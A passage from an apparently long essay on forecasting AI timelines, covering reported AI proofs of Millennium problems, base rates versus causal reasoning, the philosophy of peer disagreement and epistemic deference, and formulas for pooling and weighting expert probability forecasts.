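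On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents showed that the equations can break down, and that the proof passed a check in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI said the agents needed about 88 hours (quoted in Willison, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026).

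Ten weeks later, a proof appeared of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found it with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

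Few people had expected an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, even after Navier–Stokes. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at dinner asked him the evening before the announcement whether such a proof was still several years off. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters had put it at 2035 only a week earlier. Häggström (2026) calls it a huge surprise in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, although OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on open problems in October.

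Hassabis was nearly right about the problem and the date, though another company got there first. The experts who thought AI couldn't do original mathematics were badly wrong about the following year's models. The base rate accurately summarized how quickly human mathematicians had solved such problems, but it contained no information about when machines would start solving them.

### Did the 10% forecast fail?

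The forecast may still count as correct for 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts the answer as "yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. For assisted solutions, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. Without such a report, the answer is "no".

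The institute's rules for awarding the money require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Many forecasters who gave low probabilities assumed that the question's resolution depended on this process. A two-year wait from September 2026 would end in September 2028, after the 2027 deadline. The process took more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay would also run past 2030.

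But the question doesn't explicitly require a prize. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the Clay Institute wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance", but adds that the unhurried evaluation is still valuable and that people will have to work hard to understand the proof. A lenient judge could count this as a credible report of a solution, while a strict one would wait for the institute's final decision.

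Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the median. If the answer for 2027 is "no", his Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.0004 and the median expert's 0.01. If it is "yes", he would get 0.96 and the median expert 0.81. Either way, his score would mostly reflect how he read the rules, since he expected more from AI than most of the panel.

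Other forecasters answered differently worded questions. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035 in mid-2026, from only 17 forecasters. It requires an AI working independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude for much of the Riemann work, so that proof may not count even after publication. In November 2025, a larger group of 230 gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, in answer to isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

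If the Forecasting Research Institute does count the 2026 proofs, that single surprise can't prove that the experts were wrong to say 10%, but it can change how much someone trusts them. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the panel is well calibrated on AI mathematics and a 20% chance that the events it rates at 10% really happen half the time. The outcome had a 10% chance under the first explanation and a 50% chance under the second. After seeing it, the reader should raise the probability of the second explanation from 20% to 0.10/(0.08 + 0.10), or about 56%.

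The reader should make such a large change in response to one event only if they would also have noticed the event not happening, and AI's failures to solve problems are rarely reported. The Riemann proof also adds less evidence than an independent surprise would, because rapid improvement in the same kind of model probably explains both the proof and the first surprise. The proof is good evidence that the panel underestimated AI progress in mathematics, especially alongside its other low forecasts in the field, but it is much weaker evidence about when robots will do plumbing.

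### Do base rates apply to AI at all?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson applied Kahneman and Lovallo's distinction between inside and outside views to AI and proposed past jumps in economic growth as the reference class. The world economy had doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. Another jump by a factor of 60 to 250, the range he found in the past, would make it double every three weeks to three months, so relying on past cases didn't make his forecast conservative.

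Yudkowsky replied in *The Weak Inside View* that the outside view works best on problems "drawn from a barrel of causally similar problems", such as writing a student thesis. Farming, industry and AI had different causes, so he saw no reason why AI should follow a pattern set by the other two. He gave the example of Moore's law, which describes how steadily human engineers have increased the number of components on a chip. If machines that think much faster took over the engineering, the growth would have a different cause and the old rate might not hold. He thought people could still reason about such a change from its causes, but should expect loose conclusions rather than exact dates.

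In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson argued that a theory should succeed on familiar cases before anyone relies on it for unfamiliar ones. Economists had tested their ideas about growth on plenty of data, while Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improving minds had no comparable record. Planners usually think their own project is special, and Kahneman's curriculum team could easily have thought so too. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky complained that people were choosing a favourite reference class and then refusing to discuss whether it was the right one.

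The Millennium problems support Yudkowsky's warning, because the historical rate depended on human mathematicians and stopped applying when machines began to do the work. But his own causal reasoning had misled him about what kind of project would build the leading AI systems. A base rate can fail when its cause changes, but the causal reasoning used in its place can also leave something out. A forecaster who rejects a reference class should therefore be able to name the cause that has changed and say how it affects the rate.

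### Are the numbers worth using?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think some probability estimates about AI are so poorly grounded that governments should disregard them. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a forecast. An insurer can use past accidents, but human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but AI has no equally reliable theory. That leaves subjective judgement, which they describe as a guess that looks more precise than it is.

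They add that a good forecasting record on ordinary questions can't show skill at estimating tiny risks. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. This tenfold error worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.000081, which no tournament could detect. Yet a policy that seems worthwhile at 1% may look absurd at 0.1%. They recommend choosing policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. They also argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

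Scott Alexander defended such probabilities in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), arguing that a number communicates a belief more clearly than "fairly unlikely" does, even when nobody can repeat the event. Katja Grace's argument for surveys also applies, since even a government that decides to do nothing is relying on an unstated guess. A rough number can also rule things out. Davidson's range of 1% to 18% for AGI by 2036 is far too wide to set a budget, but it conflicts with treating AGI by then as either impossible or nearly certain, unless someone has further evidence.

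Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong against tiny probabilities of extinction, particularly as a basis for coercive laws, but weaker against forecasts of AI capabilities. Capability forecasts usually involve larger probabilities, and forecasters can check the nearer ones. Narayanan himself co-wrote the LEAP paper with 22 others, and Murphy and colleagues present it as a way to replace bold claims with precise forecasts that can turn out false. The argument about democratic legitimacy also doesn't apply to a researcher deciding how to spend her own ten years.

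### When a trend is better than an analogy

Extending a trend is also an outside view, with the quantity's own past as the reference class. This avoids most arguments about which class to use, and in the persuasion tournament a simple trend rule did better than individual forecasters. A trend is usually the better choice when people have measured the quantity many times, the causes of its growth are still in place, and the forecast is about the quantity itself.

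That last condition often fails. In 2025 anyone could have extrapolated AI's rising scores on mathematics benchmarks, but the question was about Millennium problems, and no chart showed what score would be enough to solve one. Mayland said "I don't know" when an interviewer asked him whether the benchmarks were a useful guide.

The researcher has the same difficulty with time horizons, which had reached about a working week by November 2026. She can extend the recent trend, in which they doubled every four months, or the older one, in which they doubled every seven. But she also has to decide how long a task AI must be able to complete before she changes her plans.

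| Task length that would matter | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One year of work | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |
| Ten years of work | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |

The choice of task length moves the date by more than two years on the faster trend and about four on the slower one. Even the last row covers only software. HLMI also requires machines to do surgery and repair pipes, and there is no comparable trend to extend to those jobs. For them, she would have to use analogies, such as the decades factories took to benefit from electricity, and defend her choice of analogies.

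## Why should a researcher with arguments of their own move towards people who disagree?

The researcher choosing between monitoring tools and a theory of goals has looked at the trends and the analogies, and she still gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2031. Most ML researchers who answered the 2023 survey expected it much later. She learns from their answers only that other competent people disagree with her, and nothing about chips or algorithms. She may wonder why their disagreement should matter when she has arguments of her own. Philosophers have debated this question since the early 2000s, mostly using examples unrelated to AI.

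### Splitting the bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who agree to split a restaurant bill evenly. One works out in her head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times before, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine than the other tonight. Christensen thinks each should give the two answers roughly equal probability.

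The first friend's sum came to $43, but that doesn't show that the other slipped, since the other could make the same argument from her own sum. Before the bill arrived, each would have said that if they disagreed, either was equally likely to be wrong. Each also knew that she would find her own calculation convincing, so finding it convincing now is no reason to favour herself. Christensen concludes that people should judge who is more likely to be mistaken without relying on the reasoning in dispute.

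They don't have to take every answer seriously. If the second friend says $450, which is more than the whole bill, the first can ignore her. Checking that a share is smaller than the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the second friend presumably hasn't checked.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives another reason not to favour your own judgement over that of someone equally reliable. In his example, two equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and disagree about the winner in 100 of them. If the first could be 70% confident each time that she was right, she would expect to have been right in about 70 of those races. She would conclude that she was the better judge without checking any results, and the second judge could reach the opposite conclusion in the same way.

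Elga's rule is that when you disagree with someone, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in a disagreement of this kind. That is 50% if you considered the other person your equal, and 25% if you expected them to be right in three out of four disagreements.

### What if one of them reasoned better?

In an example from Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, two people with the same evidence give a hypothesis probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the evidence really supports 20%, one of them was already right, and Kelly finds it implausible that both should move equally far, to 50%.

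He also describes two people who misread evidence that supports a probability of only 30%. One says 70% and the other 90%. Splitting the difference gives 80%, which their agreement is supposed to make reasonable, although neither had a good reason for a high number. This should worry the AI safety community, whose members often compare forecasts with people who have read the same things.

Kelly thinks even the better reasoner should take other people's opinions into account. If a mathematician correctly proves a conjecture but her colleagues each independently judge the proof unsound, she should become less confident, because she knows that she makes mistakes and can't be certain that this isn't one. On Kelly's view, her belief should depend on both the original evidence and other people's reactions to it. A genuine proof can outweigh one colleague's doubts, but as more people independently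 reject it, their opinions count for more and eventually outweigh the proof.

Kelly seems right that evidence still matters after people have formed opinions about it. But his view is hard for people in a dispute to apply, since good and bad reasoning can feel the same to them. The mathematician could now settle the matter by having a computer check her proof, but the researcher has no such check for her forecast. She therefore has a reason, on Kelly's view as well as Elga's, to move at least some way towards well-informed people who disagree.

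### Are the survey's respondents her equals?

Elga's view seems to require people to abandon most of their political and philosophical opinions, because intelligent friends disagree with them. He replies that people rarely regard those friends as equals on the disputed question. For example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether humans have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. Elga thinks that if Ann tried to set aside all of these questions, there would be no definite answer to how reliable she considers Beth.

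Opinions about AI timelines also cluster with opinions on related questions. Someone who expects HLMI by 2031 probably thinks that scaling current methods may be enough and that AI will soon speed up AI research, while a sceptic may reject both. The researcher could say, like Ann, that the sceptics are wrong about so much that they aren't her equals.

This excuse is weaker for her than for Ann, because people have scored forecasts on parts of the cluster. She can check past benchmark forecasts without relying on her own view of HLMI. Those forecasts help her decide whom to trust about next year's scores, but not about 2036, and she can't settle whom to trust about 2036 by assuming that her own date is correct.

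In *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, Christensen (2011) defends the requirement to set the disputed reasoning aside. He accepts that this requirement creates some difficulties, but argues that many views that recommend less compromise face them too.

### Why ideal reasoners can't agree to disagree

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two people can't knowingly disagree about a probability if three conditions hold, even if they don't share their evidence. They start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either received any private information. They update correctly on what they learn. And their current probabilities are common knowledge, so each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

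For example, someone draws one of nine balls numbered 1 to 9, and Anna and Ben each estimate the chance that it is number 3 or 4. Anna learns only which of the ranges 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the number. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Both know how both hints work. The ball is number 1, so Anna's probability is a third and Ben's is a half.

Anna announces a probability of a third, which rules out 7–9, but Ben already knew that. Ben announces a half, which rules out everything above 4, but Anna already knew that too. When she repeats her answer of a third, Ben learns that the ball isn't number 4. If it were, Anna would at first have known only that it was 4, 5 or 6, and Ben's answer would have made her certain it was 4. The ball must therefore be 1, 2 or 3, so Ben also moves to a third.

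The general proof starts with the set of possibilities that Anna and Ben's common knowledge leaves open. This set consists of whole ranges from Anna's hints. Her probability must be the same in each of those ranges, or Ben couldn't be sure what it was. If it is *a* in every range, it is also *a* for the whole set. The same argument with Ben's ranges shows that his probability, *b*, also holds for the whole set. They started with the same prior, which assigns only one probability to the event given that set, so *a* = *b*.

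The theorem implies that ideal reasoners will end up agreeing, but not that they will settle somewhere between their starting numbers, though people sometimes cite it in favour of compromise. Ben moved all the way to Anna's number, and she didn't move at all.

The researcher and the survey's respondents don't meet the conditions anyway. They may have different priors. In Davidson's model, two people who agree about the whole history of AI can still assign very different probabilities to AGI by 2036, because they started with different probabilities that the first year of research would produce it. The respondents don't update like ideal reasoners, since the wording of the question moved their answers by 17 years. They also have never heard her forecast, so the disagreement isn't common knowledge.

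Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended Aumann's result to less ideal reasoners. If two people with the same prior keep disagreeing, at least one of them has made a mistake, but the theorem doesn't identify which. In the example, Ben learned from Anna keeping her number after she heard his. A colleague who hears the researcher's whole case and still expects HLMI in 2047 likewise gives her information that an anonymous survey response can't.

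### When an authority's view replaces your own

Some philosophers think an authority's view should replace a person's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Joseph Raz developed this idea for commands in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is normally legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they have better than judging each case themselves would. A directive should then replace some of their own reasons, because weighing it against them would mean judging each case again.

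Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to beliefs in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that if someone is more likely to reach the truth by adopting an authority's belief than by working it out alone, that belief should replace their own reasons on the matter.

Suppose an authority answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a layperson answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. Only the authority is right on 27% of the questions and only the layperson on 7%, so they disagree on 34%. A layperson who always follows the authority is right 90% of the time, while one who overrules it in a random fifth of their disagreements is right only 86%. Overruling the authority helps only if she can identify the disagreements in which she is probably right.

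*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) compares the layperson's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the clock learns practically nothing more about the time from the sundial.

Jennifer Lackey argues that people should treat an expert as an adviser, whose testimony is one piece of evidence among others, rather than let the expert's opinion replace their own reasons. Someone who has put aside all her own reasons cannot recognise when an authority says something outrageous. Similarly, Elga would believe his weather forecaster if she predicted snow, but if she predicted that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. A defender of replacement could reply that such a prediction shows the forecaster is no longer an authority, but recognising this requires some background knowledge about eggplants.

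Lackey has the better account of what testimony is, but the two views often recommend the same belief, because evidence can be so strong that one's own reasons add almost nothing. An engineer who has fitted the scaling curve for a training run may be nearly that reliable about its final loss. Nobody has shown such reliability about the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so the researcher has no authority whose date could replace her own reasoning.

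### Modesty and the Bank of Japan

Writers on LessWrong and related forums have had a similar dispute. Lewis defends a strong form of modesty, in which you should almost always give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally reliable person. If Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure, an outsider who knew only their estimates and that they were equally good judges would say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. Adam can't then use the shape of the leaves to move back towards 80%, because he already used it to reach 80% and would be counting it twice.

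Lewis still wants people to think for themselves. He distinguishes a person's all-things-considered belief, which gives due weight to other people's opinions, from what they would believe based only on their own evidence and reasoning. Forecasters often call the latter an independent impression, and Adam's is still 80%.

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) rejects this way of thinking. He once wrote that the Bank of Japan was badly damaging the economy by creating too little money. A friend asked how he could claim to know this when he wasn't an economist.

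Yudkowsky answered by comparing the bank with the stock market. He doesn't expect to predict the share prices of large companies better than the market does, because thousands of highly paid people try to predict them and quickly find out whether they were right, and anyone who spots an error can make a fortune by correcting it. But the bank's governors received no bonus when the economy grew, and no outsider could get rich by correcting their policy, so a serious mistake could persist. Less than a month after the conversation, the bank began a huge expansion of the money supply under a new governor. Yudkowsky reports that the economy then grew by 2.3%, after a trend of decline.

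He calls the example cherry-picked. It is also weaker support for outsiders than it first seems, because Nobel laureates had made the same criticism, so he was choosing between groups of experts. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he argues that choosing between experts is much easier than becoming one, just as it is easier to guess which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race than to win it. But he also mentions that the sceptical friend had recently won money from him by betting that AI would improve on certain metrics faster than he expected.

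Lewis doubts that people can reliably choose when to overrule a consensus. The best contrarians he knows of are right more often than chance, but still wrong more often than not. He recommends becoming less confident in a consensus when one of these contrarians attacks it, without adopting the contrarian's view.

Modesty runs into a problem when applied to itself. Weatherson points out that giving equal weight to both sides is a philosophical position that many philosophers reject, so someone who followed it consistently might have to stop believing in it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that fully conciliatory views give incoherent advice in this case, and defends giving ground on many subjects but not on disagreement itself. Lewis makes a similar exception and admits that it is inelegant. Christensen told the philosophy magazine 3:16 AM that he suspected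 he was "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be".

That is a difficulty for a general theory of disagreement, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to ignore a survey about AI, because the exception covers only disagreements about how to respond to disagreement.

### Who profits from an accurate ten-year forecast?

Yudkowsky's test is more useful to the researcher than his example. Someone who predicts the loss of an expensive training run has a strong incentive to be right, and finds out within months. Benchmark forecasters have weaker incentives, and Hypermind's earned very little for their forecasts. ESPAI respondents received the same payment whatever they answered, and they keep it even if their HLMI forecasts prove wrong.

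Betting markets don't reliably show what traders believe about when HLMI will arrive. A contract might cost 50 cents and pay $1 in ten years if HLMI has arrived. At 4% interest, 50 cents in the bank would grow to 74 cents over the same period. If the market pays no interest, buying the contract makes financial sense only for traders who put the chance of HLMI above 74%, and betting against it only for those who put the chance below 26%. The price could therefore stay at 50 cents even if every trader thought the chance was 70%. And people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone have no financial reason to bet on its arrival, since they don't expect to be alive to collect.

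Investors who expect rapid progress can buy shares in chipmakers and sell them long before 2036. But share prices also depend on competition, regulation and which companies make the profits, so nobody can infer a date for HLMI from them.

By Yudkowsky's standard, the majority's ten-year forecast could easily be wrong, and a careful outsider might do better. However, the safety community isn't rewarded for accurate ten-year forecasts either. The lack of reward is a reason to trust the consensus less, but it doesn't show that any particular dissenter has done better. *Living in an Inadequate World* also warns that people who look carelessly for broken institutions will find them everywhere, whether or not the institutions are broken.

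### "They haven't engaged with the arguments"

People in the safety community often discount the majority opinion among ML researchers because most of them have never considered the case for short timelines. Elga gives an example where this kind of discount is clearly sound. His weather forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, but she doesn't know that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should give rain the probability she would give it if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore her forecast.

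To apply this to the 2023 survey, the researcher should estimate what its respondents would say now, since they hadn't seen today's reasoning models, METR's time horizons or an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The survey's date moved from 2060 to 2047 after ChatGPT came out, which shows that they respond to evidence. But they might still disagree with her. By spring 2026, the LEAP experts had seen the reasoning models and time horizons, though not that autumn's proofs, and their median year for AGI was still 2050.

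An argument differs from a new fact because experts may already know it and think it weak. Lewis therefore recommends estimating how much the argument would change their views, lowering that estimate because people overrate their own arguments, and then showing them the argument to check.

For example, a researcher might be 80% sure that her argument for short timelines is strong. She thinks a strong argument has a 70% chance of persuading each of her colleagues, and a weak one a 30% chance. She shows her argument to ten of them and persuades three. If they judged it independently, this result is about 30 times as likely for a weak argument as for a strong one, so her confidence should fall from 80% to about 12%. If they discussed it first, her confidence should fall by less.

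Her reasoning is circular if her only evidence that the other seven didn't understand is that they weren't persuaded. No disagreement could then count against her. A roboticist who expects HLMI in 2080 could dismiss her in the same way, since she has probably never engaged with the arguments about why soft objects are hard for robots to handle.

### "There are no experts on this"

The other common argument is that people should give more weight to their own views because, as Holden Karnofsky has observed, AI forecasting has no established field of experts.

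Whether that follows depends on how much less trustworthy the lack of expertise makes each forecast. If the researcher had been giving the survey three times as much weight as her own forecast, hers had 25% of the total weight. If both forecasts become half as trustworthy, hers still gets 25%. If only the survey becomes half as trustworthy, the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1 and her forecast gets 40%.

The researcher therefore needs a reason to think that the problem affects the respondents more than it affects her. Lewis asks, "How are you better?" She could reasonably answer that she has spent a year on a forecast to which they gave a few minutes, or that her earlier predictions scored well. She can't answer that she sees how close HLMI is and they don't. That would assume her forecast is right, like the judge who decides she is good at horse races by assuming she called them correctly.

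A researcher may have good reason to trust her own judgement over a typical survey respondent's, but not over the average of all the responses. Lewis notes that if people's errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses is about ten times as accurate as a single guess, so a crowd of mediocre forecasters can beat a good one. If most respondents make the same mistake, though, averaging their answers won't remove it.

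He also thinks that when a subject has no reliable experts, people should have little confidence in any answer, including their own. Lower confidence can change what the researcher should work on even if she keeps 2031 as her even-odds date. She would give more probability to both very early and very late dates. Her chance that HLMI arrives after 2028 might fall from 75% to 70%, and her chance that it arrives after 2036 might rise from 15% to 25%. The monitoring tools would then have an expected value of 0.70 and the theory 0.75, so she should switch to the theory even though she hasn't deferred to anyone.

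## How can an expert forecast and one's own be combined in numbers?

If the researcher decides to give other people's forecasts some weight, she needs a way to combine two probabilities into one. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to do all the work of an AI company's researchers by the end of 2030, while the median expert on a large panel gives 15%.

### Full deference

The simplest option is to adopt the panel's number. She defers fully about an event if, for every number x,

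P(event | the expert says x) = x

The left side is the probability she assigns to the event after learning that the expert's probability is x. If the panel says 15%, she also says 15%, regardless of her own evidence. Philosophers call this principle Reflection.

Reflection leads to a contradiction when a researcher applies it to all the opinions of an expert who is unsure of their own expertise. Suppose the researcher wants to defer to whichever of two forecasters, Maya and Tom, is better, and Maya is only 80% sure that she is the better one. If the researcher assumes that Maya is better, logic requires the researcher to be 100% sure of that, but adopting all of Maya's opinions would mean being only 80% sure.

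A popular fix is to adopt the opinions Maya would have if she learned that she was the better forecaster. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show that this is too weak. You could count as deferring to an expert even if you knew that she would give the truth, whatever it is, a probability of only 20%. They propose that deferring to someone means preferring to use their probabilities rather than your own for any decision. They prove that this is equivalent to a rule called Total Trust: if you learn that the expert's estimate of something is at least t, yours should be too. Deferring in this sense also means expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as you are on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

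A follow-up post, *Local trust*, applies the idea to experts on a single subject, such as a rain forecaster. Suppose she says 75% on 50 days, and it rains on 35 of them. On another ten days she says 100%, and it rains on all ten. When she says at least 75%, it rains 75% of the time, as Total Trust requires. But when she says exactly 75%, the best forecast is 70%. Someone who knows this would rather bet on her numbers than on their own guess, but can still improve on hers. Similarly, the researcher can think the panel forecasts better than she does without having to copy its 15%.

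### Two ways to average

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the two forecasts, (1 − w) × one's own probability + w × the expert probability, where w is the weight on the expert forecast. With equal weights, forecasts of 60% and 15% combine to 37.5%.

The main alternative uses odds, which are p/(1 − p). A probability of 60% is odds of 1.5, and 15% is odds of about 0.176. Log-odds pooling averages the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to

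pooled odds = (own odds)^(1 − w) × (their odds)^w

With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of 1.5 × 0.176, or about 0.514. Dividing 0.514 by 1.514 gives a probability of about 34%.

| Weight on the panel | Linear pooling | Log-odds pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 49% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 26% | 23% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |

In this example the weight matters much more than the formula, and the two methods never differ by more than four percentage points. They differ much more when one party is nearly certain. If the panel had said 1%, equal weights would give 30.5% with linear pooling and 11% with log-odds pooling. If it had said 0.1%, they would give 30% and 4%. Lowering the panel's forecast from 1% to 0.1% therefore barely changes the linear result but cuts the log-odds result by more than half. Such a large cut is sensible only if the panel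 can really tell those two probabilities apart.

Adamczewski considered log-odds pooling for the ESPAI but found that it didn't work because many respondents answered 0% or 100%. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability 0 even if everyone else says 90%. Extreme answers can be replaced with milder ones, but the result then depends heavily on the values chosen. For HLMI, log-odds pooling roughly reproduces the survey's ordinary average if answers below 10% are raised to 10% and those above 90% are lowered to 90%. He thought this adjustment was extreme because the survey itself had asked when the chance would reach 10% and 90%.

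Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, argue that the right formula depends on what the numbers represent. Linear pooling is exactly right when one of two models is correct and nobody knows which. If the researcher thinks her model of AI progress and the panel's are equally likely to be correct, and an event has a 60% chance under one and a 15% chance under the other, its probability is the average, 37.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends linear pooling with a similar example, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the listener doesn't know whom to trust.

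Some experimental evidence also supports this. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports tests on 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters, with weights learned from earlier questions. Linear pooling was at least as well calibrated as a strong benchmark forecaster for 69% of the pairs, and log-odds pooling for 26%. Language models may not err in the way people do, so this is only weak evidence about panels of experts.

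### When the answer should be more extreme

A pooled forecast should sometimes be closer to 0 or 1 than any of the individual forecasts. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example with a basket that contains one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it comes up heads. The chance that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3. If two forecasters both saw that flip, both say 2/3, and they are right. If they saw different flips of the same coin, and both flips came up heads, each still says 2/3, but the right answer is 4/5. Nobody can tell from the two forecasts alone whether the forecasters saw the same flip.

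Forecasters call this adjustment extremizing. They multiply the average log-odds by a number γ greater than 1. In the coin example, the average odds are 2, and γ = 2 raises them to 2² = 4, or a probability of 4/5. According to Tammet and colleagues, extremizing has improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Extremizing is right when the forecasters have independent evidence or are individually too timid, but not when they are repeating the same evidence.

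Other work explains why averages tend to be too cautious. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that a weighted average gives the right weight to information that all the forecasters share but too little to what only one of them knows. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts with fixed weights is underconfident, and becomes more so as the forecasts disagree more.

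These results depend on the individual forecasts being sound, and many forecasts about AI haven't been. The domain experts in the persuasion tournament (XPT) gave an 8.6% chance of AI reaching the Olympiad gold standard by July 2025, which it did. Extremizing that figure with γ = 2 would have lowered it to 0.9%.

It is also easy to push in the wrong direction. Suppose that the researcher and the panel both started from a 10% chance and then collected independent evidence. Both have since moved up, so both found evidence in favour. For this situation, Tammet and colleagues give the formula

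combined odds = own odds × their odds × (1 − prior)/prior

which yields odds of 2.4, or a probability of 70%. If they had both started from 50% instead, the panel's evidence would point strongly against the event, and the same formula would give 21%. Leaving out the last factor when the prior isn't 50% counts the prior twice. An ordinary extremizing rule would see only a pooled forecast of 34% and push it towards 0 in both cases.

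The researcher and the panel have probably seen most of the same evidence, including benchmark scores, METR's time horizons and companies' spending, so she has little reason to extremize unless she or the panel knows something important that the other doesn't.

### How many experts is a survey?

A large panel deserves more weight than a single expert, but not in proportion to its size. Suppose each of n forecasters makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent forecasters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent forecasters the group is worth:

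m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), n experts count as n independent sources if there is no correlation between them, and as one source if the correlation is perfect.

If ρ is 0.3, the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI are equivalent to about 3.3 independent forecasters. The first ten respondents would be equivalent to 2.7, and a million to no more than 3.3, because the equivalent number, m, can never exceed 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, also discuss the surprising result that an extra expert whose views correlate with the others' usually adds very little.

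The value of 0.3 for ρ is only an assumption. If ρ were 0.1, the respondents would be equivalent to about ten independent forecasters, and if it were 0.01, about 97. ρ is the correlation between people's errors, so nobody can measure it for HLMI dates before HLMI arrives.

One can estimate ρ from questions that have already been settled. With many forecasters, ρ is roughly the squared error of their average forecast divided by the typical squared error of one forecaster. If individual forecasters have a mean squared error of 100 and their average forecast has a mean squared error of 30, ρ is about 0.3. The ESPAI's old milestones would be a natural starting point, but few have a clear outcome, and many of those that do depended on the same advances in language models.

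Other fields have better data. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) used 530 experts' assessments of 580 quantities from their own fields, which researchers could check. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found that how much a panel's experts agreed did not predict how well the panel performed. The researcher therefore can't estimate ρ, or the panel's accuracy, from how close together the answers are.

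Even good data might not be enough to learn the best formula. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that if experts' information can be correlated in any way, the number of past cases needed grows exponentially with the number of experts. The formula above avoids this problem by using the same correlation for every pair of forecasters, which is surely too simple.

The formula helps in choosing w. Suppose the researcher's errors are as large as a typical respondent's but uncorrelated with the respondents' errors. She then counts as one forecaster and the survey as 3.3, so the survey should get about 77% of the weight and she should get 23%. If her squared errors were typically half as large, her share would rise to about 38%. But if her errors correlate with the respondents' as strongly as theirs do with one another, she is one more respondent, and her forecast should get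 1/2,779 of the weight. To justify a large share, she needs different evidence, or a different way of thinking about it, as well as skill at forecasting.

### Weights from a track record

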